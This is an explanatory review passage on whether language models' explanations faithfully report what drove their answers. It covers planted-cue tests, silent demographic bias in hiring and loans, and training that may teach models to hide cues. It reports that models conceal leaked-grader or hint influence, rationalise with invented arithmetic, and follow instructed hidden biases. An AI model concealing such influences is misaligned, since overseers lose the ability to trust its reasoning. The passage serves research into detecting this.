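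Consistency also improved on average when the follow-up questions were paraphrases of the original. Chen and colleagues report an improvement on every collection, but in their figures, consistency on BoolQ paraphrases fell from 73.9% to 72.3%. GPT-4 wrote the related questions for both training and testing, so the gains might be smaller on questions from real users.

A model can become more consistent by changing its explanations or its answers. Before training, Llama 2 correctly cited release dates to explain why one superhero film came out after another, but its answers to related questions rarely fitted that explanation. After training, it gave the same explanation and its answers fitted it, which was an improvement because the explanation was true. But the method can also teach errors, and Chen and colleagues' own example of a consistent answer is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly".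 When they used Llama 2 to produce its own training data, consistency rose by 4.4% on one collection, but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained for a different kind of consistency, in which the same input words influence both the answer and the explanation. A model answered a multiple-choice question and wrote five explanations. The researchers used LIME to score each input word's influence on the answer and on the text of each explanation, then calculated the rank correlation between the answer's scores and each explanation's scores. They trained the model to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest.

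For Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Admoni and colleagues report the second change as a 57% improvement, though the absolute gain is only about 0.03. On science questions, the worst correlation rose from −0.019 to 0.018. They describe this as nearly doubling, but a percentage gain from a negative number is meaningless. For a Qwen model, the worst correlation barely changed, from 0.1083 to 0.1087. Showing Llama only the best explanations, without the worst ones for contrast, lowered its average correlation to 0.11.

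These correlations are hard to interpret without a baseline. LIME gives different scores when rerun, so even the scores from two runs on the same answer would not correlate perfectly. If they correlated at only 0.3, then 0.21 would be fairly close to the practical limit.

The improvements also depended on how the researchers measured influence. Training with LIME scores brought little improvement as measured by integrated gradients, and vice versa. The two methods ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but if the second figure is the average share of the top three in common, two random rankings would produce the same figures. The training may therefore have taught the model to score well on one method.

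In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank make the more basic objection that tests like these compare a model's outputs with one another, and so measure self-consistency, not faithfulness to the model's inner workings. In the complaint example, the word "charged" might strongly influence both the label "billing" and the explanation "The customer sounds angry". The two sets of word scores would then match even though the customer's anger had played no part in the decision.

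## Planted cues and whether the explanation mentions them

Comparing a model's outputs with one another can't establish what caused an answer, so researchers add a possible cause themselves, called a planted cue. In the complaint example, the cue is the line "My neighbour thinks it's a technical fault". If adding it changes the label from "billing" to "technical", the line probably caused the change, and a complete explanation should mention it.

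The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on each question without the cue and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer, and run the model again.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the one the cue points to.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases acknowledge the cue, meaning that they cite it as a reason for the answer.

### Which cases to count

Suppose the company has four labels and tests 1,000 complaints, none of which the model labels "technical" at first. When the neighbour's opinion is added, the model changes 120 labels to "technical", changes 40 to one of the other labels and leaves 840 the same. Of the explanations, 660 mention the neighbour, but 600 of these dismiss the opinion. The other 60 cite it as a reason, and all of them are for complaints that the model changed to "technical".

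The 60 acknowledgements should be divided by the 120 complaints that moved to "technical", which gives 50%, because the explanation can only report the cue's influence where the cue had some. Dividing by all 1,000 complaints is misleading. It makes the model look secretive if we count the 60 acknowledgements (6%) and open about the cue if we count the 660 mentions (66%).

Some of those 120 would have moved without the cue, because models can change their answers between runs. The 40 moves to labels that nobody suggested give an estimate. Each complaint had two such labels, so about 20 complaints moved to each kind of alternative by chance, and perhaps 20 moved to "technical" by chance too. In general, if s answers moved to the cued option, a of them came with an acknowledgement, q answers moved to an uncued option and there are k options,

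corrected rate = a / (s − q/(k − 2)).

In this example, the rate is 60/(120 − 20) = 60%. The formula assumes that explanations of chance changes never acknowledge the cue and that chance changes spread evenly over the options. The second assumption fails if "technical" was the right label for many complaints and the model's answers to them already varied. Rerunning the complaints without the cue and counting the changes to "technical" is safer. If there are 50, the cue accounts for only 70 of the 120 changes, and the rate is 60/70 = 86%.

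### The first results

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this kind of test in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning to support it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a suite of tasks, yet the explanations never mentioned the order. In another version, the prompt suggested an answer. Turpin's team also asked questions on which a social stereotype favoured one answer, and the models justified stereotyped answers without citing the stereotype.

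The 36-point drop in accuracy measures how strongly the cue influenced the answers, not how often the explanations left it out. A model could lose just as much accuracy while citing the cue in every explanation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six cues and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

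| Cue | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| User's opinion | "I think the answer is (A)" |
| Earlier answer | A scripted earlier reply in which the model chose A |
| Marked pattern | Ten examples with a black square beside the chosen answer, then a question with a square beside A |
| Answer key | Data tags that list A as the answer |
| Leaked grader | Program code that accepts only A |
| Unauthorised access | A message that the model has gained access to the system and that the answer is A |

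When a planted cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of thought that left out the cue were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so the length of a chain of thought is not evidence that it discloses the cue.

### Rates for newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested similar cues on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The five cues that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

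The type of cue made a large difference, but some of that difference may come from answers changing by chance. Young ran each plain question once and did not subtract chance changes. A sixth cue, which only moved the chosen option to the top of the list, changed 186 of 5,976 answers. The last column below shows what the rates would be if chance alone changed that many answers for every cue.

| Cue | Answers moved | Acknowledged | Acknowledged, less 186 chance moves |
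|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 50% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 59% |
| Answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 80% |
| Leaked grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 83% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 84% |

The order of the cues stays the same, but the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 44 points to 34. The missing correction affects weak cues most because chance changes make up a larger share of their cases.

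Anthropic had reported that this kind of test no longer worked on its recent models because they rarely used the cues. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (Redwood Research, 2026) checked this by running the six cues from 2025 on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several GPT-5.6 models. All of them still followed cues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the black squares to a wrong answer on 24% of the questions, although it almost never followed the user's opinion.

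All 30 models' explanations mentioned cues toward wrong answers more often than cues toward right ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Part of this gap is an artefact of the test. A cue toward the right answer can only change a model's answer if the model first got the question wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without any cue. Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. The test counts these recoveries as cases where the cue changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention it. The correction that Chen, Benton and colleagues used misses them because it assumes that chance changes are spread evenly across the other answers. When Redwood Research dropped every question that a model got right in any of five attempts without a cue, the median gap fell to 19 points.

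The remaining gap could be real, because a model that adopts a wrong answer has to override its own reasoning, and it can do that by citing the cue. When the cue points to the right answer, the model can often find a valid argument for it and doesn't need to mention the cue.

Among the 30 models, those with downloadable weights acknowledged cues most often. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues more often than most others but rarely acknowledged them, whereas the older GPT-5 acknowledged them fairly often. However, the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models show users only a summary of their chain of thought. The full reasoning may have cited a cue that the summary left out, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of models that show their full reasoning.

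### What counts as an acknowledgement

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the cues in the 2025 study and 74.8% in Young's. Young used more explicit cues and possibly a later version of the model, but the measured rate also depends on which model does the judging. Redwood Research had two models judge the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. Claude 3 Opus, which dates from around the time of the original study, found a rate close to 39%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found a much higher one.

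One transcript shows why judges disagree. DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the next step for a competent patient who refused insulin. Its reasoning repeatedly favoured respecting her refusal, option C, but also returned several times to leaked grader code that accepted only B. At one point it decided on B because of the code, then went back to C. The visible response chose B, citing the patient's age and isolation but not the code. Opus 4.8 counted this as an acknowledgement because the switch to B followed the code. Claude 3 Opus did not, because the reasoning had argued against relying on the code.

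*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three methods of checking whether explanations acknowledge the planted cue, using the same 10,276 cases. Matching key phrases gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a match raised the rate to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge gave 69.7%. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the combined method gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. In 883 of those cases only the combined method found an acknowledgement, compared with two in which only Sonnet did.

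The phrase-matching method accepts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet's task was to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the combined method and seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young didn't check the verdicts against human labels, so the results don't show which method is right.

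The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer may omit the cue simply because it omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who receives only the final answer wouldn't learn about the cue.

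### Cues that arrive indirectly

A model working as an assistant may learn from an email or browsing history, rather than from the question, what a user wants to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested such cues on 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material from which the model must infer the preference.

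Gema and colleagues required the chain of thought to include an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user, not just a mention of the cue. All 15 models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the user's preference. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

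Some explanations may leave out the cue because the answer matched it only by coincidence. Averaged over the models, 43 to 58% of answers matched the cue, depending on the condition. Half the cues pointed each way, so answers that took a side at random would also match about half the time. The researchers counted only scenarios in which the model took no firm stance without the cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If cues from tools have less influence, more of their matches will be coincidences, with no decision to follow the cue that could appear in the chain of thought.

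### Rationalising and changing course

An explanation that leaves out the cue can either support the cued answer smoothly or support one answer before the model gives another. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) separated these patterns in models that answer questions about images.

The models had to decide which of two objects was closer to the camera. Each question came in two versions, one with a cue toward the right answer and one with a cue toward the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as asterisks around an option, and others were in the image, such as a thicker box around an object. When a model followed the cue in both versions, GPT-4.1 classified its chain of thought as relying on the cue, discarding it or not mentioning it. GPT-4.1 also flagged chains of thought whose reasoning supported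 the correct answer but whose final answer was wrong.

In one flagged case, a model observed that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was "indeed closer". In the complaint example, the equivalent would be "The customer disputes a duplicate charge, which is a billing matter. Label: technical." A reader who had never seen the cue could tell that something was wrong.

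Smooth rationalisation has no such warning sign. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4. An analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from 4, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to it.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that abrupt changes could alert a monitoring system to hidden influences. Using them this way would require knowing how often they happen without a cue, because an ordinary mistake can look the same. An abrupt change can also come with an acknowledgement of the cue. One model described its answer as spatially impossible but gave it anyway, writing that it had to follow the hint.

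Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, acknowledged cues far more often than models trained on examples of reasoning, which almost never did. The models trained by reinforcement learning still acknowledged cues in images less often than cues in text. Like the models in Redwood Research's test, they acknowledged a cue more often when it conflicted with the right answer.

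### Whether silence means the reasoning was idle

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a missing cue shows only that an explanation is incomplete. A chain of thought compresses much computation into a few sentences, and those sentences may still have produced the answer. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models: in every setting, at least 80% of the chains omitted the cue. They then applied other tests to the chains that omitted it.

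One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain mattered. Among cases where the explanation didn't mention the planted cue, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 72% of the time with larger models. However, three dots are an extreme edit, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model may behave unpredictably when someone edits its reasoning into something it would never write.

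Another test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer changes. Among the Llama 3.2 3B chains that didn't mention the cue and could be tested this way, at least half contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The test is lenient because a chain passes if any one step has this effect, so longer chains have more chances to pass.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times, to see whether a model that left out the cue once would mention it on another attempt. If c of the n samples that followed the cue acknowledge it, the probability that at least one of k samples does so is

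1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With a professor's opinion as the cue, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16. They take the rise as evidence that the model's reasoning used the cue all along but that a single explanation often had no room for it.

The rise is weak evidence because random acknowledgement could also produce it. If a model acknowledged the cue at random in 13% of its explanations on every question, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 explanations would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random acknowledgement would make the probability rise similarly for every cue, whereas it hardly rose for answer keys and black squares in the small models. But a cue that a model acknowledges only 0.2% of the time would reach 3% after 16 attempts, so different starting rates could explain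 the contrast. A customer also receives only one explanation, which may not mention the cue even if another of the 16 would.

Their most direct evidence comes from swapping chains of thought between prompts. Let p(prompt, chain) be the probability of the cued answer. Then

direct effect = p(cued, plain chain) − p(plain, plain chain),

indirect effect = p(plain, cued chain) − p(plain, plain chain),

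where the plain chain is the one the model wrote without the cue and the cued chain is the one it wrote with it. Suppose the probability of "technical" is 0.10 for the original complaint with its own chain. Adding the neighbour's opinion but keeping that chain raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the opinion and inserting the chain written under its influence raises it to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. Much of the cue's influence then passes through the written reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the neighbour.

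When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, so chains that don't mention the cue do affect answers. But some chains state the answer before they end, and the model may simply copy it. An indirect effect therefore doesn't prove that the arguments in the chain mattered.

The language model that judged whether a chain acknowledged the cue was also unreliable. Only 36% of the acknowledgements it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on chains that contained none of the cue's words, and reached the same conclusions.

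*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that reasoning that omits a cue often isn't purely an after-the-fact justification, and that models may leave out information because writing it down doesn't help them reach an answer. For example, with the neighbour's opinion in the prompt, a model might write "A double charge suggests a fault in the payment system" and choose "technical". That sentence could have led the model to the label, although the model wouldn't have written it without the neighbour's opinion.

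In a brief response, Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. Their completeness requirement supports a stronger reply. The test is designed so that a cue that changes the answer is a critical cause of it, so an explanation that omits the cue is incomplete and, under that requirement, unfaithful.

But they go too far when they also say such explanations violate causal relevance, the requirement that each step matters to the answer. The swapping experiment shows that failing to mention the cue isn't enough to show a violation. They concede that a high acknowledgement rate wouldn't show that the other steps mattered, or that the explanation included every important cause.

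### Training models to acknowledge cues

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write reasoning from which an observer can tell whether a cue changed the answer:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and again without it.
2. An observer model reads the first answer and its chain of thought, and predicts the second answer.
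3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought to be open about the cue's influence. It has ten attempts to produce a version that leads the observer to the right prediction.
4. Training makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

They score the observer by

√(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the observer identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. If a model blamed the neighbour for every label, an observer who believed it would have a recall of 1 but a specificity of 0, for a score of 0. Training therefore can't succeed by teaching the model to confess every time.

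The method raised the observer's score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points when it had to predict answers to more general related questions. The method also failed to carry over to cues that argue against an answer, such as "My neighbour says it's definitely not a billing problem". The models may have learned to report a familiar kind of influence without getting better at reporting influences in general.

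This training aims to make the model acknowledge the cues that influence it, rather than ignore them. Hase and Potts point out that a trained model may still defer to a supposed professor, as long as it says so in its reasoning.

### Training models to ignore cues

Consistency training has the opposite aim. The standard method takes the model's response to the plain question and trains the model to give the same response when the cue is present. The plain question contains no cue, so that response can't mention one, and the model learns not to mention the cue as well as not to be swayed by it.

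Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, avoid this by training on how often the model chooses the cued answer, not on the text of its response. Let p be the share of samples that choose the cued answer when the cue is present and p₀ the share without it. Each sample written with the cue receives the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p),

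where T is 1 if the sample chose the cued answer and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the neighbour's opinion raises the share of "technical" labels from 5% to 40%. A sample that chooses "technical" gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other sample gets 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. The reward ignores whether the explanation mentions the neighbour.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on that cue and five others. After standard training, the models acknowledged the trained cue less often, and the new cues less often on average. Rate matching caused no significant fall in acknowledgement of any new cue and raised GPT-OSS-20B's average, but GPT-OSS-20B still acknowledged the trained cue less often than before. Rate matching reduced the influence of new cues as much as standard training did for Llama, and more for GPT-OSS-20B. Leaving the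 explanation out of the reward removes the direct pressure to leave cues unmentioned, but evidently doesn't always prevent acknowledgement from falling.

Random changes in the models' answers may affect these results. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, so models this small probably guessed often. Each model answered each question once with the cue and once without. A model that chose the cued option a quarter of the time regardless of the prompt would seem to switch toward it on about 19% of questions (0.75 × 0.25). It would switch away equally often, so subtracting the second rate from the first would remove this noise on average. Imran and colleagues report both rates but calculate acknowledgement from all switches toward the cue.

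### Why less influence and more acknowledgement are separate goals

The acknowledgement rate can fall without the model becoming more secretive. In the first example, the neighbour's opinion moved 100 complaints, 60 with an acknowledgement and 40 without. Suppose the company tries three kinds of training.

| Training | Labels the cue moved | Acknowledged | Acknowledgement rate | Moved silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
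| None | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| Removes influence mainly where the model admits it | 50 | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| Reduces influence and discourages mentions | 60 | 6 | 10% | 54 |
| Encourages acknowledgement only | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 |

In the second row, the acknowledgement rate falls by two thirds, although the number of silent cases stays the same. In the third row, the opinion changes fewer labels, but the explanations leave more of the changes unacknowledged. The last row has the highest acknowledgement rate, but the neighbour still changes as many labels as before.

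Gema and colleagues therefore multiply the two quantities:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − acknowledgement rate).

Even this figure can mislead if researchers look only at the difference between two conditions. When Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute information to its source, the gap in silent influence between tools and user messages narrowed for seven of the 15 models. For Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because silent influence rose for user messages rather than falling for tools.

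Whether a cue should influence the label depends on the cue. The company would want its model to ignore a neighbour's guess, but if the customer wrote "Your engineer found a fault in the payment system", the label should probably change and the explanation should cite the engineer.

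## Demographic influences that explanations leave out

Researchers test for the influence of a person's sex or ethnicity with counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ in only one chosen feature. They can't remove these traits as cleanly as a planted cue, such as a neighbour's guess, because most names suggest something about both. Researchers might give a model the same résumé twice, once from "Emily Sullivan" and once from "Keisha Sullivan". If the name changes the decision, an explanation that cites only qualifications has left out a cause.

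### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models up to 120 résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a short, generic prompt, interview rates differed little. When the prompt also described a real company and its culture, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The clear differences all favoured Black and female candidates.

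Asking models for reasons changed their decisions. With Meta's details in the prompt, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap largely disappeared when the models wrote a short chain of thought first, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. A bias measured without explanations may therefore be absent when the model has to explain its answer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) checks for this by testing models on anonymised résumés with and without a required explanation.

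Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often in one scenario. For 63 résumés, its decision differed between versions of the same résumé, and its reasoning never cited the demographic details. In one pair, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker had the same engineering degree and military IT career. Claude called Williams "interview-worthy despite some format issues" but rejected Baker, citing his résumé's format and his lack of experience at modern technology companies. The two candidates differed in both race and gender, so this example can't show which one affected the decision.

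The warnings in the prompts may have encouraged the models to leave race out of their explanations. One was that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences, and a model trained to follow instructions is unlikely to write that race counted in a candidate's favour.

Karvonen and Marks don't report rerunning identical résumés, so some of the 63 decisions may have flipped by chance. But chance flips are unlikely to explain why Claude never acknowledged the influence of demographics. If demographics caused only 31 of the flips and Claude acknowledged their influence 10% of the time, the probability of finding no acknowledgements would be 0.9³¹, or about 4%.

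For four open models, Karvonen and Marks also tested whether race and gender influenced the decisions from the inside. They averaged a model's internal activity over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction u. They then changed each list of internal numbers v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. After this edit, the two groups look the same along that direction. Doing this for both race and gender cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all.

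The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Gemma 3 12B had favoured graduates of two historically Black colleges over graduates of two mostly white ones by 7.6 points on average. After the edit, it favoured graduates of the mostly white colleges by about 2 points. This is good evidence that race mattered, and not only the colleges' prestige or location. However, the check for silent reasoning used commercial models, so the study doesn't provide both kinds of evidence for any single model.

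### An automated search

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of attributes as well as the test. They had seven models act as recruiters, loan officers and university admissions officers, using between 1,336 and 2,500 applications per task. The search has six steps:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts and take three from each. Ask o3, an OpenAI model, which attributes might influence a biased reader. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
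2. Have a second model write two versions of each application, one that strengthens the attribute and one that weakens or reverses it. A third model rates up to 100 pairs per attribute. Drop the attribute unless at least 75% of the pairs change little else.
3. Run the tested model on the original applications. Drop any attribute that it cites in more than 30% of its explanations.
4. Run the tested model on both versions, starting with 200 applications and adding more at each stage.
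5. Among the pairs where the decision flipped, have another model check whether the explanations cite the attribute. Drop the attribute if they do so in more than 30% of cases.
6. Test whether the flips favour one version, and stop early if the answer is clear.

Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute that survives all six steps an "unverbalized bias".

### McNemar's test

The last step is McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. Suppose a model receives 1,000 loan applications, each in two versions, one from a member of a minority religion and one from a member of the majority religion.

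| | Majority version approved | Majority version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 550 | 60 |
| Minority version rejected | 30 | 360 |

The model approves 61% of the minority versions and 58% of the majority versions, a gap of 3 points. The gap comes entirely from the 90 flips. If religion had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

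(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10.

Chance alone gives a value this large only about 0.16% of the time. But if researchers test 60 attributes that have no effect, the probability that at least one reaches 10 is about 9%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual 5% limit by the number of attributes. With 60 attributes, the limit is 0.083%, so the result above isn't significant. With 2,000 applications and the same proportions, the statistic would be 20, which is easily significant even after the correction.

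Checking the results at every stage also creates more chances for a lucky result, so the test demands stronger evidence early on. If z is the normal cut-off for the final limit and t is the share of applications tested so far, the limit at that stage is

2(1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With 60 attributes, the p-value must be below about 2 in 100 billion after a quarter of the applications and about 2 in a million after half. The search also drops an attribute if its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%. Early stopping cut the total cost by about a third.

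Arcuschin and colleagues apply the correction separately to each combination of model and task. Across all 21 combinations, the expected number of false detections among the 52 biases they report is at most about one.

### Results for seven models

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each model favoured a group or quality. A range covers different tests of the same attribute, such as one that changed pronouns and another that changed first names.

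| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black 3.3 | Women 2.1, good English 3.5, formal tone 3.3 | Minorities 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Good English 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | Minorities 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.7–2.8, good English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Women 2.8–3.0, Black 2.8–3.4 | Women 1.5–1.7 | Women 2.6–2.7, minorities 2.6–2.9 |
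| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black 2.7–3.1 | Women 2.1 | None |
| QwQ-32B | Women 3.1–3.7, Black 3.5–5.1, Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2, minorities 2.0–2.2 | Women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 2.8–5.1, Black 3.0–3.7 | Minorities 3.7–6.0 | Minorities 4.6 |

In the six models other than Grok, Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial, ethnic or religious biases, all favouring the minority. The 43 findings aren't all independent, since four of them are different tests of Claude's preference for women in hiring. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for bias against these groups, but they have no direct evidence of this.

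In the loan decisions, a single sentence gave the applicant's religious affiliation, and Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. In another test, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude suspected fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the same figure a "strong income level" when it described him as African American.

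Most attributes that affected decisions are not on this list because the models cited them in their explanations. On the loan task, the search dropped 96 of QwQ-32B's 99 significant attributes for this reason, and 104 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 107. The two models come from the same base model, but only QwQ learned to reason by reinforcement learning. That training made no visible difference here, although in other studies it had made models much more likely to acknowledge planted cues.

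To test whether the search could find hidden biases, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow a bias and conceal it. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and correctly dropped all 40 that they had told the model to state openly. But the secret instructions were *always* to approve one version and reject the other, so the experiment doesn't show how well the search finds a shift of only 3 points.

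### Flips that would have happened anyway

As with planted cues, if chance changed the decision, the explanation omits nothing. In the invented example, if chance caused the 30 flips against the trend, it probably caused about 30 in the other direction too, so religion changed only about 30 decisions.

Suppose the model cites religion in 24 of the 30 decisions that religion changed. Its true acknowledgement rate is 80%, but the search divides 24 by all 90 flips and gets 27%. That is below the 30% ceiling, so the search wrongly reports the bias as hidden.

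Arcuschin and colleagues ran the tested models at a temperature of 0.7 and took one response to each version. They fixed the random seed, but that doesn't prevent decisions from flipping by chance once the text has been edited, and they don't report rerunning identical applications. McNemar's test can account for chance flips because they go both ways equally often. The evidence that these attributes influence decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the explanations leave out that influence.

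For five of the biases, Arcuschin and colleagues report the gap, the p-value and the number of pairs, which is enough to estimate how many flips went in each direction. The last column below is calculated by assuming that every flip against the trend, and an equal number with it, happened by chance and went unacknowledged.

| Bias | Flips with and against the trend | Acknowledged, all flips | Acknowledged, without chance flips |
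|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, loans: minority ethnicity | 120 and 30 | 1.7% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans: good English | 148 and 71 | 1.0% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans: formal tone | 97 and 32 | 2.4% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring: Spanish | 68 and 21 | 11.8% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions: women | 132 and 76 | 10.9% | 41% |

The first three models still acknowledge almost nothing after the correction. But Gemini's rate rises above the ceiling, so a corrected search might not have reported Gemini's preference for women as hidden. Arcuschin and colleagues state that the test for religion used all 2,500 applications, in which case the 12.4% becomes 47%. But the width of their confidence interval suggests that the test stopped after about 1,500, which would give 28%. These corrected figures are probably too high, because some flips against the trend may be real. A minority religion could count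 against a few applicants even if it helps more of them.

In a further experiment at temperature zero, Gemma 3 12B judged about 1,336 résumés for nine attributes, with three newly written sets of pairs for each attribute. Every effect had the same direction across the three sets. However, the four attributes flagged as significant in earlier runs had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the other five, which included willingness to relocate, averaged 2.0. An attribute flagged as a bias therefore doesn't necessarily matter more than one that wasn't flagged.

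A fair baseline would include reruns and name swaps within a group, such as replacing "Emily" with "Anne". If these swaps change as many decisions as replacing "Emily" with "Keisha" does, many of the changes seen with "Keisha" may have nothing to do with race.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, included a rerun control. They had models score 572 unchanged CVs seven times and drew up shortlists of five. On average, 29.6% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's overall shortlist fell out of the top five in any one run, compared with 18.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding a name or demographic label removed 24.5 to 50% of Luna's shortlisted candidates and 3.7 to 14.8% of Sol's. Without the rerun figures, readers could easily have attributed these changes to demographics, when they were mostly noise.

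The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because a rerun rescored every candidate while a demographic edit rescored only one. This may be why Sol's shortlists changed more in reruns than after edits. Neither model showed a statistically significant demographic effect on average scores, but Ul Haq and colleagues caution that noise could be masking one. JEV, a model that returns probabilities without writing any text, was much steadier, so effects of less than 0.4 points out of 100 were detectable.

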